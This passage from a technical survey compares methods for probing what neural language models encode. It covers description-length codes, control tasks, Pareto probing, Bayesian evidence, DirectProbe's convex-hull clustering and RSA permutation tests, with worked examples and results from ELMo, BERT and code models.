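where *p*ᵢ is the probability that the probe trained on the first *t*ᵢ examples gives to the next block's labels. No probe has seen the block it encodes, so every loss in the sum is a held-out loss. Voita and Titov ended their blocks at 0.1%, 0.2%, 0.4% and so on, roughly doubling each time up to 100% of the dataset.

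In the following made-up example, there are 800 examples with four possible labels, so the first block costs 2 bits per label.

| Labels sent | Training examples | A: loss per label | A: bits | B: loss per label | B: bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–100 | none | 2.0 | 200 | 2.0 | 200 |
| 101–200 | 100 | 0.6 | 60 | 1.5 | 150 |
| 201–400 | 200 | 0.4 | 80 | 1.0 | 200 |
| 401–800 | 400 | 0.3 | 120 | 0.5 | 200 |
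| Total | | | 460 | | 750 |

Suppose that after training on all 800 examples, the probes for representations A and B are both 95% accurate on new data, with a loss of 0.25 bits per label. Final accuracy can't distinguish the two representations, but encoding the labels takes 290 more bits with B because its probe learned more slowly.

If Bob had had the final probe from the start, the labels would have taken only 800 × 0.25 = 200 bits. Voita and Titov interpret the remainder, 260 bits for A and 550 for B, as the bits needed to describe the probe itself. On a learning curve, the remainder is the area between the curve and its final level. *Does Compression Imply Generalization?* (2026) gives this interpretation some formal support by proving that the online code's excess length is an upper bound on the description length of the trained weights, under a code based on the weights that the training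 algorithm tends to produce.

Voita and Titov also tested a variational code, which sends the probe's weights explicitly. Alice and Bob agree on a prior distribution over the weights, and the number of bits Alice needs to send each weight depends on how far it departs from the prior and how precisely Bob needs to know it. Training the probe to minimise the total code length also removes units the probe doesn't need.

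### Control tasks and probe settings

Voita and Titov repeated Hewitt and Liang's part-of-speech experiment on ELMo, using an MLP with two hidden layers of 1,000 units. The table gives description lengths from the online code, in thousands of bits.

| ELMo layer | Accuracy, real tags | Accuracy, control task | Description length, real tags | Description length, control task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
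| 0 | 93.7 | 96.3 | 173 | 302 |
| 1 | 97.5 | 91.9 | 96 | 515 |
| 2 | 97.3 | 89.4 | 115 | 717 |

Layer 0 gives each word a fixed vector. The control labels are also fixed for each word, while the real tags can change with context, so the probe was more accurate on the control labels. But the control labels took far more bits to encode because the probe had to learn them word by word. Under the variational code, the control task also needed a larger probe. At layer 1, training shrank the probe's two hidden layers to 55 and 35 units for the real tags, but only to 272 and 260 for the control task.

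To test stability, Voita and Titov used ten MLPs with one or two hidden layers of 50 to 1,000 units. At layer 0, accuracy was higher on the control task than on the real tags in eight of the ten settings, but the real tags had the shorter code in all ten. The online code for the real tags took 163,000 to 173,000 bits at layer 0, 87,000 to 96,000 at layer 1, and 107,000 to 116,000 at layer 2. They conclude that description length makes it unnecessary to search for a good probe setting.

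That conclusion is too strong, because accuracy on the real tags also put the three layers in the same order in all ten settings. Description length was no more stable in this respect. The code length for the control task varied widely, from 275,000 to 438,000 bits at layer 0, because smaller probes are worse at memorising. The results across random seeds are better evidence that description length is stable. Layer 1 was more accurate than layer 2 with one seed (97.5% against 97.3%) and less accurate with another (97.4% against 97.5%), but their description lengths stayed well apart over five seeds. All of these tests used MLPs and about 950,000 training labels, so they don't show whether the score is stable for other kinds of probe or for small datasets.

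Voita and Titov then compared ELMo with a copy that had random weights above layer 0. In part-of-speech tagging, probes on layer 1 reached 97.8% accuracy with an online code of 192,000 bits for the trained model, and 95.7% with 294,000 bits for the random one. The accuracies look close partly because both are near 100%. The gap is also visible in the error rates, which were 2.2% for the trained model and almost double that, 4.3%, for the random one.

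The online and variational codes gave mostly consistent results. They ranked layers 1 and 2 differently on two of seven tasks, but the differences were small. On a third task, deciding whether two phrases refer to the same thing, the variational code at layer 2 was slightly shorter for the random model than for the trained one, while the online code was clearly shorter for the trained model.

Zhu and colleagues had problems with both codes. With a uniform prior, the variational probe usually gave every input the same label. The online code depended on the order of the examples, and its early blocks sometimes needed more than log₂ *K* bits per label, especially when they contained an uneven mix of labels. A probe trained on a handful of examples can assign high probability to the wrong label, which log loss penalizes heavily.

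There is some evidence, though only correlational, that description length is related to what a model does. Belinkov reports that Lovering and colleagues (2021) found that a model's predictions were more consistent with a property when the property was easier to extract by this measure.

### When learning curves cross

Whitney, Song and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating representations by the complexity of learning low-loss predictors*, object that both accuracy and description length depend on dataset size. If we plot a probe's loss on new data against the number of training examples, validation loss is the height of the curve at one size, and description length is the area under the curve up to that size. If the curves of two representations cross, either score can rank them differently on a larger dataset.

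Their theoretical example shows why curves might cross. The label is 1 if a fixed, hidden subset of the input bits has an odd sum, and 0 otherwise. One representation is a copy of the label with some values flipped at random. A probe can use it almost immediately but can never correct the flipped values. The other representation is the raw input, which is useless at first. With enough examples, though, a probe can solve for the hidden subset and predict every label correctly.

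A made-up example with four possible labels shows the effect on both scores. A probe trained on representation C learns quickly but then stops improving, while one trained on D learns slowly but eventually does better.

| Labels in the dataset | C: final loss per label | D: final loss per label | C: total bits | D: total bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.6 | 1.4 | 200 | 200 |
| 200 | 0.5 | 0.9 | 260 | 340 |
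| 400 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 360 | 520 |
| 800 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 560 | 680 |
| 1,600 | 0.5 | 0.1 | 960 | 840 |
| 3,200 | 0.5 | 0.1 | 1,760 | 1,000 |

D has the lower loss from 400 labels onwards, but C still has the shorter code at 800. The ranking by description length changes later because the total includes the code lengths of all the earlier blocks. A researcher with 800 labels would therefore choose D by final loss and C by description length.

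Whitney and colleagues found the same pattern in MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. They compared the raw pixels with vectors from a classifier trained on CIFAR-10 photographs and from a variational autoencoder (VAE) trained to reproduce the digits from eight numbers. The values are in nats (1 nat is about 1.44 bits).

| Score | Photograph classifier | Raw pixels | VAE |
|---|---|---|---|
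| Loss, 60 examples | 0.88 | 1.54 | 0.70 |
| Description length, 60 examples | 123 | 147 | 94 |
| Loss, 31,936 examples | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.13 |
| Description length, 31,936 examples | 2,165 | 5,002 | 4,898 |

As the training set grew, the VAE went from the lowest loss to the highest. At 31,936 examples, its description length was still slightly shorter than that of the raw pixels. The ranking of ELMo's layers on part-of-speech tagging also changed with training-set size. Layer 0 had the shortest description length with 461 examples and by far the longest with 474,838.

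### Setting the loss instead of the number of examples

Whitney and colleagues propose choosing a target loss, ε, and measuring what it takes to reach it. Let L(*n*) be the average loss on new data after training on *n* examples. They define two scores:

- ε sample complexity is the smallest *n* for which L(*n*) ≤ ε.
- Surplus description length is the sum of L(*n*) − ε over every *n* for which L(*n*) is above ε. On the plot, it is the area between the learning curve and a horizontal line at ε.

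If the loss never rises as examples are added, collecting more data doesn't change either score once the curve has reached ε. If the curve hasn't reached ε, the researcher can report only a lower bound. With 60 MNIST examples and ε = 0.1, the surplus description length was at least 117 for the photograph classifier, 141 for the pixels and 88 for the VAE. These bounds are the ordinary description lengths minus 6, so they rank the representations in the same order. Unlike the ordinary description lengths, they also show that no representation has reached the target yet.

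With the larger dataset, probes needed 3,395 examples to reach a loss of 0.1 on the photograph classifier's representation and 31,936 on pixels, but had not reached it on the VAE's representation. On ELMo, probes needed about 238,000 examples for layer 1 and about 475,000 for layer 2, and had not reached the target for layer 0.

However, the ranking now depends on the target loss ε. In the made-up example, C ranks first with a target of 0.6, which it reaches after 100 examples with a surplus of 140 bits. D needs 400 examples and has a surplus of 280 bits. With a target of 0.3, D ranks first. It needs 800 examples and has a surplus of 440 bits, but C never reaches the target, so its surplus grows without limit. The MNIST ranking also depends on ε. The VAE's loss was already 0.70 after 60 examples, so a target of 0.75 would have put it first.

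For applications, Whitney and colleagues suggest taking ε from the system's requirements. This works well for an engineer who needs, say, a detector with 80% accuracy, but a researcher who asks whether a layer encodes part of speech has no such requirement. For research, Whitney and colleagues suggest training a large model on the raw inputs and using its validation loss as ε. The researcher then has to choose the large model and the amount of training data instead of ε. Whitney and colleagues acknowledge that both scores also depend on the type of probe and how it is trained.

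### Plotting accuracy against complexity

Researchers can vary the complexity of the probe instead of the number of examples. Pimentel, Saphra and colleagues (2020), in *Pareto Probing*, argue that choosing either the most accurate probe or the simplest one gives misleading results. They train many probes on each representation and plot accuracy against complexity. A probe is Pareto optimal if no other probe is both simpler and more accurate, and the optimal probes form a frontier. The area under the frontier, called the Pareto hypervolume, summarises it in one number, though they recommend always showing the frontier as well.

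One study measured the complexity of linear probes by the rank of the weight matrix, which is the number of independent directions the probe reads, and by the nuclear norm, which is related to rank but also grows with the size of the weights. For MLPs, it shuffled the labels of individual words and measured how accurately the probe could fit the shuffled training data.

BERT did surprisingly badly at part-of-speech tagging when complexity was measured by the nuclear norm. In Basque, Finnish and Turkish, both fastText and "one-hot" vectors, which encode only a word's identity, gave higher accuracy than BERT at every level of complexity. Pimentel, Saphra and colleagues blame the task, because looking words up in a dictionary built from the training data correctly tagged 72% to 87% of test words, depending on the language. They therefore recommend full dependency parsing, in which the probe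 must work out the grammatical structure of a whole sentence. On this task, with complexity measured by shuffled labels, BERT's hypervolume in English was 0.57, compared with 0.40 for fastText. BERT also led in Basque, Finnish and Turkish, but not in Marathi, where it scored 0.25 and fastText 0.27.

BERT's poor result in tagging may be partly due to the measure as well as the task. Training adjusted the one-hot vectors along with the probe, while BERT's vectors stayed fixed, and the nuclear norm doesn't include the changes to the one-hot vectors. The norm also depends on scale. If every vector in a representation were half as long, a linear probe would need weights twice as large to make the same predictions, and its nuclear norm would double. Ferreira, Rozanova and colleagues (2021) warn in *Does My Representation Capture X?* that representations with fewer dimensions may reach their maximum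 accuracy at lower complexity, which makes them look better. They advise comparing representations of the same size where possible.

Pimentel, Saphra and colleagues also criticise description length, because a researcher could choose a prior that makes a favoured probe look simple. This applies most directly to the variational code. The online code has no explicit prior over weights, but Alice and Bob agree on the architecture and training procedure beforehand. The description length does not include these choices, yet they also determine which patterns can be learned with few bits.

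### Choosing the probe by Bayesian evidence

Immer, Torroba Hennigen and colleagues (2021), in *Probing as Quantifying Inductive Bias*, let each representation have the probe that suits it best. They treat a representation R and a probe specification P as one model, where P sets the architecture and a prior over the weights **w**. They score the pair by its evidence, the probability it gives to the observed labels when averaged over the prior:

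evidence(R, P) = ∫ p(labels | **w**, R) p(**w** | P) d**w**.

A probe that is too simple gives the labels a low probability whatever its weights are. A probe that is too flexible could fit many different sets of labels, so only a small share of its prior falls on weights that fit the observed ones. A representation's score is its highest evidence across the probes considered.

The evidence is the probability a Bayesian probe assigns to all the labels. It equals the probability of the first label, times the probability of the second given the first, and so on. Each factor is the probe's prediction for one label after learning from the earlier ones, so the negative logarithm of the evidence is the length of an online code whose probe updates after every label.

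Immer and colleagues considered linear probes and MLPs with one or two hidden layers of 100 units, each with a range of penalties on large weights. Across 28 tasks, random vectors never had higher evidence than trained representations. This was an easy test because they drew a new random vector for every token, so the vectors contained no information, unlike those of an untrained encoder.

FastText had higher evidence than BERT for verb tense and for every word-level property in Turkish, perhaps because it builds its vectors from parts of words, and Turkish words have many suffixes. BERT was better at labelling grammatical relations in all the languages tested. On both kinds of task, the best probe for an informative representation usually had at least one hidden layer. Linear probes could also overfit. On German part-of-speech tagging with BERT, the gap between training and test loss widened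 when the penalty on weights was weak.

On two sentence-level tasks, answering yes-or-no questions and recognising whether one text follows from another, a linear probe was best for every representation. But the evidence was barely higher than for random vectors, so Immer and colleagues suspect that the probes mostly ignored the representation and predicted the most common label. Finding that a linear probe is best therefore doesn't show that a property is linearly encoded.

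The method still depends on the list of candidate probes and their priors. *Scalable Simulation-Based Model Inference with Test-Time Complexity Control* (2026), which deals with Bayesian model selection in general, points out that the evidence penalises complexity as defined by the prior, which may not suit the task. It adds that the integral for the evidence is usually intractable, so researchers have to approximate it. *Estimating Implicit Regularization in Deep Learning* (2026) objects that a single number can't distinguish between possible reasons a representation makes a task easier to learn.

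### Use in 2025 and 2026

Researchers still use the online code, mainly on smaller or specialised models. *Gender Encoding Patterns in Pretrained Language Model Representations* (2025) used description length to study gender information. *Preliminary Insights in Chronos Frequency Data Understanding and Reconstruction* (2026) applied the online code and a control task to Chronos, a time-series model. To reduce computation, it updated one probe continuously and replayed older examples instead of training a new probe for every block.

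*Probing Subphonemes in Morphology Models* (2025) measured how well models of word formation encode features of speech sounds. To compare datasets of different sizes, it divided the number of bits needed to send every label at log₂ *K* bits each by the length of the online code. This ratio removes the effect of having more labels to send, but it still rises with dataset size because the extra bits used while the probe is learning are spread over more examples. For representation D in the made-up example, the ratio is 1.5 with 400 labels and 6.4 with 3,200.

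Other work has applied the code outside probing. *Evaluation Framework for Highlight Explanations of Context Utilisation in Language Models* (2025) used it to test explanations that mark the important parts of a model's input. *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors* (2026) describes it as well suited to analysing fine-tuning, because the number of weights in a neural network is a poor guide to its effective complexity.

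Studies of large language models mostly report accuracy or AUC instead. *Code Correctness Is Linearly Decodable from LLM Hidden States Before Generation* (Di Cicco, 2026) used a model's hidden states, taken before it wrote any code, to predict whether its code would be correct. A linear probe reached an AUC of 0.881 on held-out tasks, and none of the non-linear classifiers did better. The dataset had 444 programming tasks, so Voita and Titov's first block, 0.1% of the data, would have contained less than one example. The blocks could be larger, but the online code would then measure little of the early learning that distinguishes it from a final score.

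## DirectProbe: clusters and margins in place of a chosen classifier

Researchers who use description length or Bayesian evidence still have to decide which probes to consider. Zhou and Srikumar designed DirectProbe to avoid that decision. They argue that any fixed choice can be unfair, because one representation may work best with a linear probe and another with an MLP. They compared their 21 classifiers, logistic regression and 20 MLPs, on 25 combinations of encoder and task. Logistic regression was the most accurate in seven combinations and an MLP in the other 18. When the task was to name the grammatical relation between two words, for example, logistic regression was best for both RoBERTa models, but an MLP was best for ELMo and both BERT models.

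### Every classifier that fits the training data

Nobody can test every possible classifier, so Zhou and Srikumar start from the set of classifiers that fit the training data. For a family of classifiers H, a representation E and a labelled dataset D, this set is

V_ε(H, E, D) = {h in H : the training error of h on D, represented by E, is at most ε}.

They call this set the ε-version space, extending a machine-learning term from the early 1980s. If ε is 0, the set contains only classifiers that make no training errors.

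Zhou and Srikumar claim that a larger version space makes it easier to learn a classifier that works on new examples. However, they don't define the size of this set, which usually has infinitely many members, and instead look at the gaps between groups of examples with different labels. Every boundary that fits the data has to pass through these gaps, so wider gaps leave room for more boundaries. The definition of the version space also involves only training error, so the set includes classifiers that fail on new data.

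### How the algorithm works

DirectProbe finds the groups by merging examples step by step, using convex hulls. The convex hull of a set of points is the smallest region without dents or holes that contains them all, like the area inside a rubber band stretched around pins.

1. Treat each training example as its own cluster.
2. Find the two closest clusters with the same label, measuring the distance between their averages.
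3. Check whether the convex hull of the combined cluster would overlap the hull of any cluster with a different label.
4. If there is no overlap, merge the two clusters. Otherwise, keep them apart and go on to the next closest pair.
5. Repeat until no more clusters can merge.

To check for overlap, the program looks for weights **w** and an offset *b* such that **w**·**x** + *b* is at least 1 for every point in one cluster and at most −1 for every point in the other. If they exist, a flat boundary separates the clusters and their hulls don't overlap.

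DirectProbe then returns the number of clusters, the distance between each pair of clusters with different labels, and a classifier that assigns a new example the label of the cluster with the nearest hull. The distance is the width of the widest empty band that separates the two clusters.

The four-point examples from the first section show what the method can detect. In example (a), with points at (±1, ±10) labelled by the sign of the first coordinate, DirectProbe merges the two points with each label because the segments joining them don't touch. It ends with two clusters at a distance of 2. Dividing the second coordinate by ten, which reversed the sign of the distance–label correlation, changes neither the number of clusters nor the distance between them. In example (b), where opposite corners of a square share a label, DirectProbe can join one pair of corners, but joining the other pair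 would make the two segments cross. It ends with three clusters for two labels, which correctly indicates that no flat boundary can separate the labels.

The algorithm always tries the closest pair first, so it may not find the smallest possible number of clusters. DirectProbe's clustering and prediction took between 7 minutes and 6 hours per task on BERT-base, while tuning and training the 21 classifiers took about 2 to 31 hours.

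### Linear classifiers inside the method

DirectProbe doesn't require the researcher to choose a classifier, but it checks whether clusters overlap by searching for a linear classifier that separates them. If a flat boundary can separate every pair of labels, no merge causes an overlap, and the algorithm ends with one cluster per label. If some pair has no such boundary, it ends with more clusters than labels. Comparing the two counts is therefore a test of linear separability.

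Zhou and Srikumar found one cluster per label in 24 of their 25 combinations. In part-of-speech tagging with 17 tags, for example, BERT-base, BERT-large, RoBERTa-base and ELMo each had 17 clusters, and a linear support vector machine (SVM), which looks for the boundary with the widest margin, fitted all the training data. In such cases the clusters are the researcher's original labelled groups, and the distance between two of them is twice the margin of a linear SVM. The number of clusters doesn't show which probe will do best on new examples either, as Zhou and Srikumar acknowledge. An MLP was the most accurate classifier in 17 of these 24 combinations.

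The exception was RoBERTa-large, which had 1,487 clusters for the 17 tags. Zhou and Srikumar conclude that its best classifier is not linear. However, a linear SVM fitted 99.97% of the 16,860 training words, getting only about five wrong. A few exceptions can evidently split the data into more than a thousand clusters, so the number of clusters is a poor measure of how far a representation is from being linearly separable. It is also a poor guide to accuracy, since the best classifier reached 94.3% on RoBERTa-large and 89.5% on BERT-large, which had only 17 clusters. Zhou and Srikumar suggest that researchers could discard clusters of one or two points as noise, but they kept all clusters in their own experiments.

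The result can also depend on the software that searches for boundaries. Zhou and Srikumar warn in the program's documentation that, without the licensed solver Gurobi, the program checks for overlap with a linear SVM, which is less stable and may produce different clusters. They objected to trained probes partly because of the choice of optimiser.

### Sample size and dimension

Cover's result implies that the cluster count can be uninformative when there are few examples per label. The task of labelling prepositions' semantic roles had 4,282 training examples and 46 labels, so an average pair of labels had about 186 examples. BERT-base's vectors have 768 dimensions, more than enough for a flat boundary to separate any labelling of 186 points in general position. If someone assigned the 46 labels at random in equal numbers, DirectProbe would still find 46 clusters.

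Part-of-speech tagging is a harder test because it has more examples per label. With 17 equally common random tags, each pair of tags would have about 1,980 examples. By Cover's formula, a flat boundary could separate almost none of these pairs in BERT-base's 768 dimensions, but about 93% in the 1,024 dimensions of BERT-large and ELMo. Finding 17 clusters is therefore stronger evidence of structure in BERT-base than in BERT-large.

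*A Closer Look at How Fine-tuning Changes BERT* (Zhou and Srikumar, 2021) applied DirectProbe to five sizes of BERT. The table gives the paper's part-of-speech results before fine-tuning, with the accuracy of the best MLP probe.

| Encoder | Dimensions | Clusters for 17 tags | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-tiny | 128 | 3,936 | 90.8 |
| BERT-mini | 256 | 2,429 | 93.8 |
| BERT-small | 512 | 17 | 94.3 |
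| BERT-medium | 512 | 17 | 94.4 |
| BERT-base | 768 | 17 | 93.4 |

They infer that small representations need more complex classifiers. We would also expect this pattern if extra dimensions made any labels easier to separate. Between BERT-mini and BERT-small, the number of clusters fell by a factor of more than 140 while accuracy rose by half a point, and BERT-base was slightly less accurate than BERT-mini. The five models differ in depth as well as dimension, so the comparison can't isolate the cause. Running DirectProbe on the same vectors with random labels would help isolate it.

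Sample size affects the distances too. When each label has one cluster, adding examples can enlarge the hulls but never shrink them, so the distance between two labels cannot grow. Adding dimensions has the opposite effect. For example, Kunz and Kuhlmann's trick of joining each vector to a copy of itself adds no information, but it would multiply every distance by √2. Distances are therefore comparable only between representations of the same examples with the same number of dimensions.

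### Do wider gaps mean better accuracy?

Zhou and Srikumar's main evidence for the distances comes from comparisons within a task. Across the 12 layers of BERT-base, the smallest distance between differently labelled clusters and the accuracy of the best classifier both tended to rise and then fall. They also compared the last layer before and after fine-tuning, which is further training of the encoder on a particular task.

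| Task | Smallest distance, before | Smallest distance, after | Best accuracy, before | Best accuracy, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Preposition role | 0.778 | 4.231 | 77.51 | 81.62 |
| Preposition function | 0.333 | 2.686 | 86.13 | 88.40 |
| Part of speech | 0.301 | 0.770 | 93.59 | 95.95 |
| Semantic relation | 0.421 | 4.734 | 86.85 | 90.03 |
| Grammatical relation | 0.345 | 1.075 | 91.52 | 94.82 |

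Distance and accuracy rose together in all five tasks, but distance didn't predict which tasks had higher accuracy. Before fine-tuning, preposition roles had the largest distance and the lowest accuracy, while parts of speech had the smallest distance and the highest accuracy. The size of the increase in distance didn't predict the gain in accuracy either. Distance grew about elevenfold for semantic relations and less than threefold for parts of speech, but accuracy rose by 3.2 and 2.4 points, respectively.

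Zhou and Srikumar also tested whether classifiers confuse labels that are close together. They divided the range of distances between labels into thirds and counted how many of the best classifier's errors involved pairs in the lowest third.

| Task | Label pairs in the lowest part | Share of all pairs | Share of errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preposition role | 555 of 1,035 | 54% | 97.17% |
| Preposition function | 324 of 780 | 42% | 96.88% |
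| Part of speech | 102 of 136 | 75% | 99.19% |
| Semantic relation | 20 of 45 | 44% | 93.20% |
| Grammatical relation | 928 of 1,081 | 86% | 99.97% |

The result for preposition functions is better evidence than the 99.97% for grammatical relations. For preposition functions, 42% of the pairs accounted for 97% of the errors, whereas for grammatical relations the lowest part already contained 86% of the pairs. Label frequency could explain some of this concentration of errors, though. Common labels have more training examples, which enlarge their hulls and bring them closer to other labels, and more test examples to get wrong. Comparing error rates for pairs of similar frequency would be a fairer test.

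### The scale of the vectors

Zhou and Srikumar used plain Euclidean distances, so an encoder or layer with longer vectors could appear to have wider gaps between clusters. Multiplying every vector by ten multiplies every distance by ten, but it doesn't change which labels a flat boundary can separate.

*A Critical Study of What Code-LLMs (Do Not) Learn* (Anand, Verma and colleagues, 2024) applied DirectProbe to language models for program code. In its results, a larger distance between clusters did not always come with higher accuracy. One task was to predict whether and how data flows between two variables. At layer 8 of CodeGen, the smallest distance was 2.57 and the average accuracy over the three labels was 75%. At layer 5 of CodeT5+ 220M, the smallest distance was only 0.06, but accuracy was 83%.

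Dimensions within one representation can also have very different scales. Timkey and van Schijndel (2021), in *All Bark and No Bite*, found that between one and five "rogue" dimensions often dominate similarities in BERT, RoBERTa and two other transformers. When they removed a single dimension from BERT's eleventh layer, the new cosine similarities between random pairs of words explained less than 5% of the variance in the old ones. They reached similar conclusions for Euclidean distance. The dimensions that dominated similarity were not the ones that most influenced the models' predictions.

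In DirectProbe, such dimensions can determine which clusters merge first and can widen the gap between two labels that differ along them. Timkey and van Schijndel recommend standardising each dimension by subtracting its mean and dividing by its standard deviation. This would change DirectProbe's distances but not whether the labels are linearly separable.

*The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026) shows how much such an adjustment can matter, although it compares the directions of trained probes instead of clusters. Ordinary cosine similarity between two probes' directions explained 56% of the variance in how well probes transferred between domains, while a version that gave more weight to directions along which the vectors vary more explained 98%. The vectors had 8,192 dimensions, but nearly all their variation lay in fewer than 100. DirectProbe's overlap check can use all 8,192, including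 those along which the vectors barely vary.

### What happens during fine-tuning

In their fine-tuning study, Zhou and Srikumar accept that the smallest distance only partly supports their earlier claim, because it describes a single pair of labels. They therefore tracked the distance from each label to its nearest neighbour in BERT-base for four tasks. All of these distances were larger by the end of fine-tuning, although some fell temporarily.

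They also correlated the distances between labels before and after fine-tuning. Enlarging all the vectors by the same factor would give a correlation of 1. The correlation fell during fine-tuning but stayed above 0.5 even in the higher layers, and the averages of the clusters moved in different directions. Fine-tuning therefore did more than enlarge the vectors, but we can't tell from the correlation how much of the growth in distance came from enlargement. The higher layers changed the most, which agrees with the results that *What Happens To BERT Embeddings During Fine-tuning?* (Merchant, Rahimtoroghi and colleagues, 2020) obtained with probes and RSA.

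A stronger test was to fine-tune BERT-base on one task and measure distances for another, which was always preposition function, with 40 labels. The examples, labels and number of dimensions stayed the same, so they couldn't account for differences in distance.

| Fine-tuning task | Labels whose nearest neighbour moved away | Labels whose nearest neighbour moved closer | Average change in distance | Probe accuracy |
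|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | – | 87.75 |
| Preposition function | 40 | 0 | +5.29 | 89.58 |
| Preposition role | 27 | 13 | +1.02 | 88.53 |
| Part of speech | 0 | 40 | −1.68 | 83.24 |

Accuracy followed the change in distance. Zhou and Srikumar had expected part-of-speech training to do harm, because it gives all prepositions the same tag, which rewards the encoder for grouping them together. The link between accuracy and distance is the best evidence that the distances carry useful information, though it comes from four versions of one encoder.

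Zhou and Srikumar also found one case in which fine-tuning lowered probe accuracy, from 86.26% to 85.08% for preposition functions in BERT-small. They ran DirectProbe separately on the training and test sets and correlated the two sets of distances. The correlation fell from 0.82 to 0.44, the lowest value after fine-tuning in any of their experiments. They suspect that the growing difference between training and test data caused the drop in accuracy, but they don't draw a firm conclusion from one case.

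This difference matters because their other distances were measured on the examples used for fine-tuning. They find it surprising that distances grow even when the labels are already linearly separable. However, log loss keeps falling as the correct label's probability approaches 1, so training can keep increasing the distances long after the model classifies every training example correctly. Larger distances between training examples may therefore partly reflect overfitting, and distances on held-out examples would be more convincing.

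### The nearest-cluster classifier

DirectProbe's classifier has no weights for the researcher to tune, and Zhou and Srikumar propose its accuracy as a benchmark for representations. The classifier always did better than labelling each example by its single nearest neighbour, but it was less accurate than the best trained classifier in all 25 combinations. The gap ranged from 0.1 points for preposition functions in BERT-base to 8.8 points for semantic relations in RoBERTa-large.

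Zhou and Srikumar report that the accuracy of the best trained classifier and the nearest-cluster accuracy are highly correlated across encoders. In their figures, the correlations are 0.88 to 0.99 for four tasks but only about 0.54 for semantic relations. On that task, RoBERTa-large ranked third of the five encoders and ELMo last by best trained classifier, and the two swapped places by nearest cluster. With only five encoders, even the high correlations are imprecise.

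Zhou and Srikumar (2023) returned to training classifiers in *METAPROBE*. They trained 1,010 for each combination of dataset and encoder and recorded how often the classifiers chose each label for a given point. They then used DirectProbe's clusters to predict these choices. The point's distances to the clusters helped but were not sufficient. The predictions also had to account for how far the boundary between two clusters would move if the point joined one of them. The nearest cluster therefore only roughly predicts which label trained classifiers will choose.

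### Later studies of code models

Anand and colleagues used DirectProbe to test whether models of code represent relations between tokens linearly. They usually found more clusters than labels and concluded that the models encode these relations non-linearly, so simple probes aren't enough. But their cluster sizes don't support this conclusion for data flow. In five of the seven models for which they list cluster sizes, the last layer had four clusters for three labels, and one of those clusters contained a single training example. Flat boundaries could therefore separate the labels of the other 3,599 examples perfectly. The models all used the same examples, so the lone example may be the same mislabelled one each time.

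Their evidence is stronger for the distance between two tokens in a program's syntax tree. With five possible distances, CodeBERT's last layer had ten clusters of 178 to 1,042 examples each, so a few odd examples can't explain the extra clusters. However, the result depended on the tokens and the model. When one token was a keyword and the other was a name, such as a variable name, four of the eight models had exactly five clusters in their last layers.

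Wu, Verma and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Understanding What State Space Models Learn About Code*, relied on nearest-cluster accuracy. They compared RoCoder, a transformer, with CodeSSM, a state space model that combines information from different tokens through long learned filters instead of attention. The two models were similar in size and had the same amount of training data. Before fine-tuning, CodeSSM did better on syntax. After fine-tuning to infer variable types, CodeSSM lost some information about nearby syntax, while RoCoder gained some.

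Wu and colleagues chose DirectProbe to remove any effect of classifier training. It removes the variation between training runs, but labeling points by their nearest cluster is still one particular classifier, and another might have ranked the models differently. Other evidence supports their diagnosis. CodeSSM was already known to do worse than RoCoder at type inference, and an analysis of its filters showed that fine-tuning had shifted the early ones in a way that could disrupt its use of context. Design changes based on this analysis improved type inference by up to 2 F1 points.

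In *Loss-Invariant Projections as Passive Probes of Learned Representations*, Chandrasekhar and Melnyk (2026) measure vectors along random directions that stay fixed throughout the encoder's training, which avoids fitting boundaries to labels. They find that a property can become easier for a trained linear probe to recover without becoming more visible along these directions.

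## Correlating similarity matrices instead of training a probe

DirectProbe does not require the researcher to choose a classifier, but it still searches for boundaries between labels. Representational similarity analysis (RSA) and centred kernel alignment (CKA) do not fit anything to the labels. Both convert a set of vectors into a matrix of similarities between every pair of items, then measure how closely it agrees with a second matrix, which can come from labels, another layer or a different encoder.

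### RSA step by step

Diedrichsen, Berlot and colleagues (2020), in *Comparing representational geometries using whitened unbiased-distance-matrix similarity*, divide RSA into calculating distances, comparing tables and testing the result. Suppose we want to know whether one layer of an encoder reflects the parts of speech of 100 words in context:

1. Calculate the distance between every pair of vectors, which gives 100 × 99 / 2 = 4,950 distances. Common choices are Euclidean distance and one minus the correlation between the two vectors.
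2. Correlate the distances with the label differences for the same pairs, as in the distance–label test from the first section.
3. Shuffle the labels among the items many times, and repeat step 2 each time to find out what correlations arise by chance.

RSA can also compare two encoders. The second encoder runs on the same 100 items, and its distances replace the label differences in step 2. Step 3 then shuffles the order of the second encoder's items. RSA never compares the encoders' vectors directly, so the vectors can have different numbers of dimensions.

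Step 3 is a permutation test. If *b* of *m* shuffles give a correlation at least as high as the real one, the p-value is (1 + *b*) / (1 + *m*). For example, if 4 of 999 shuffles do, the p-value is 0.005. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) uses this formula for similarity scores of all kinds.

The shuffle has to move whole items, not the 4,950 separate entries, because pairs that share an item are not independent. If one word has an unusual vector, all 99 of its distances are large. Diedrichsen and colleagues calculate that, when the vectors differ only by random noise, two squared distances that share an item correlate at 0.25. The difference between items 1 and 2 and the difference between items 1 and 3 both include the noise in item 1, which accounts for half the variance of each, so the two differences correlate at 0.5. If the noise is normally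 distributed, the correlation between the squared differences is 0.5² = 0.25.

A standard significance test assumes that all 4,950 pairs are independent, so it would count a correlation of just 0.03 as significant. Shuffling whole items preserves the dependence between pairs, since each item keeps its own set of distances. However, the shuffle assumes that the items are interchangeable. Gröger and colleagues warn that grouped items, such as several sentences from one document, need a restricted shuffle that preserves the grouping.

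A permutation test also needs enough items. In example (a) from the first section, the points (±1, ±10) are labelled by the sign of their first coordinate. Four points can be split into two pairs in only three ways. The real labels give a correlation of −0.496, and the other two splits give −0.504 and 1.000. Two of the three splits, including the real one, have a correlation at least as high as the real labels do, so the p-value is 0.67. With two equal classes, four items can't give a p-value below 0.33, and getting below 0.05 takes at least eight items.

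Measurement noise in brain recordings also makes every distance too large on average. If the noise is similar in neighbouring conditions, it makes those conditions look alike. Diedrichsen and colleagues simulated pure noise with a correlation of 0.15 between neighbours, and ordinary RSA selected a model that grouped neighbours together about 77% of the time. The bias disappeared when they calculated each distance by multiplying differences from separate recordings, whose noise is independent. A frozen encoder usually gives the same vector every time it processes an input, so its distances don't have this problem.

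### Linear CKA and what it ignores

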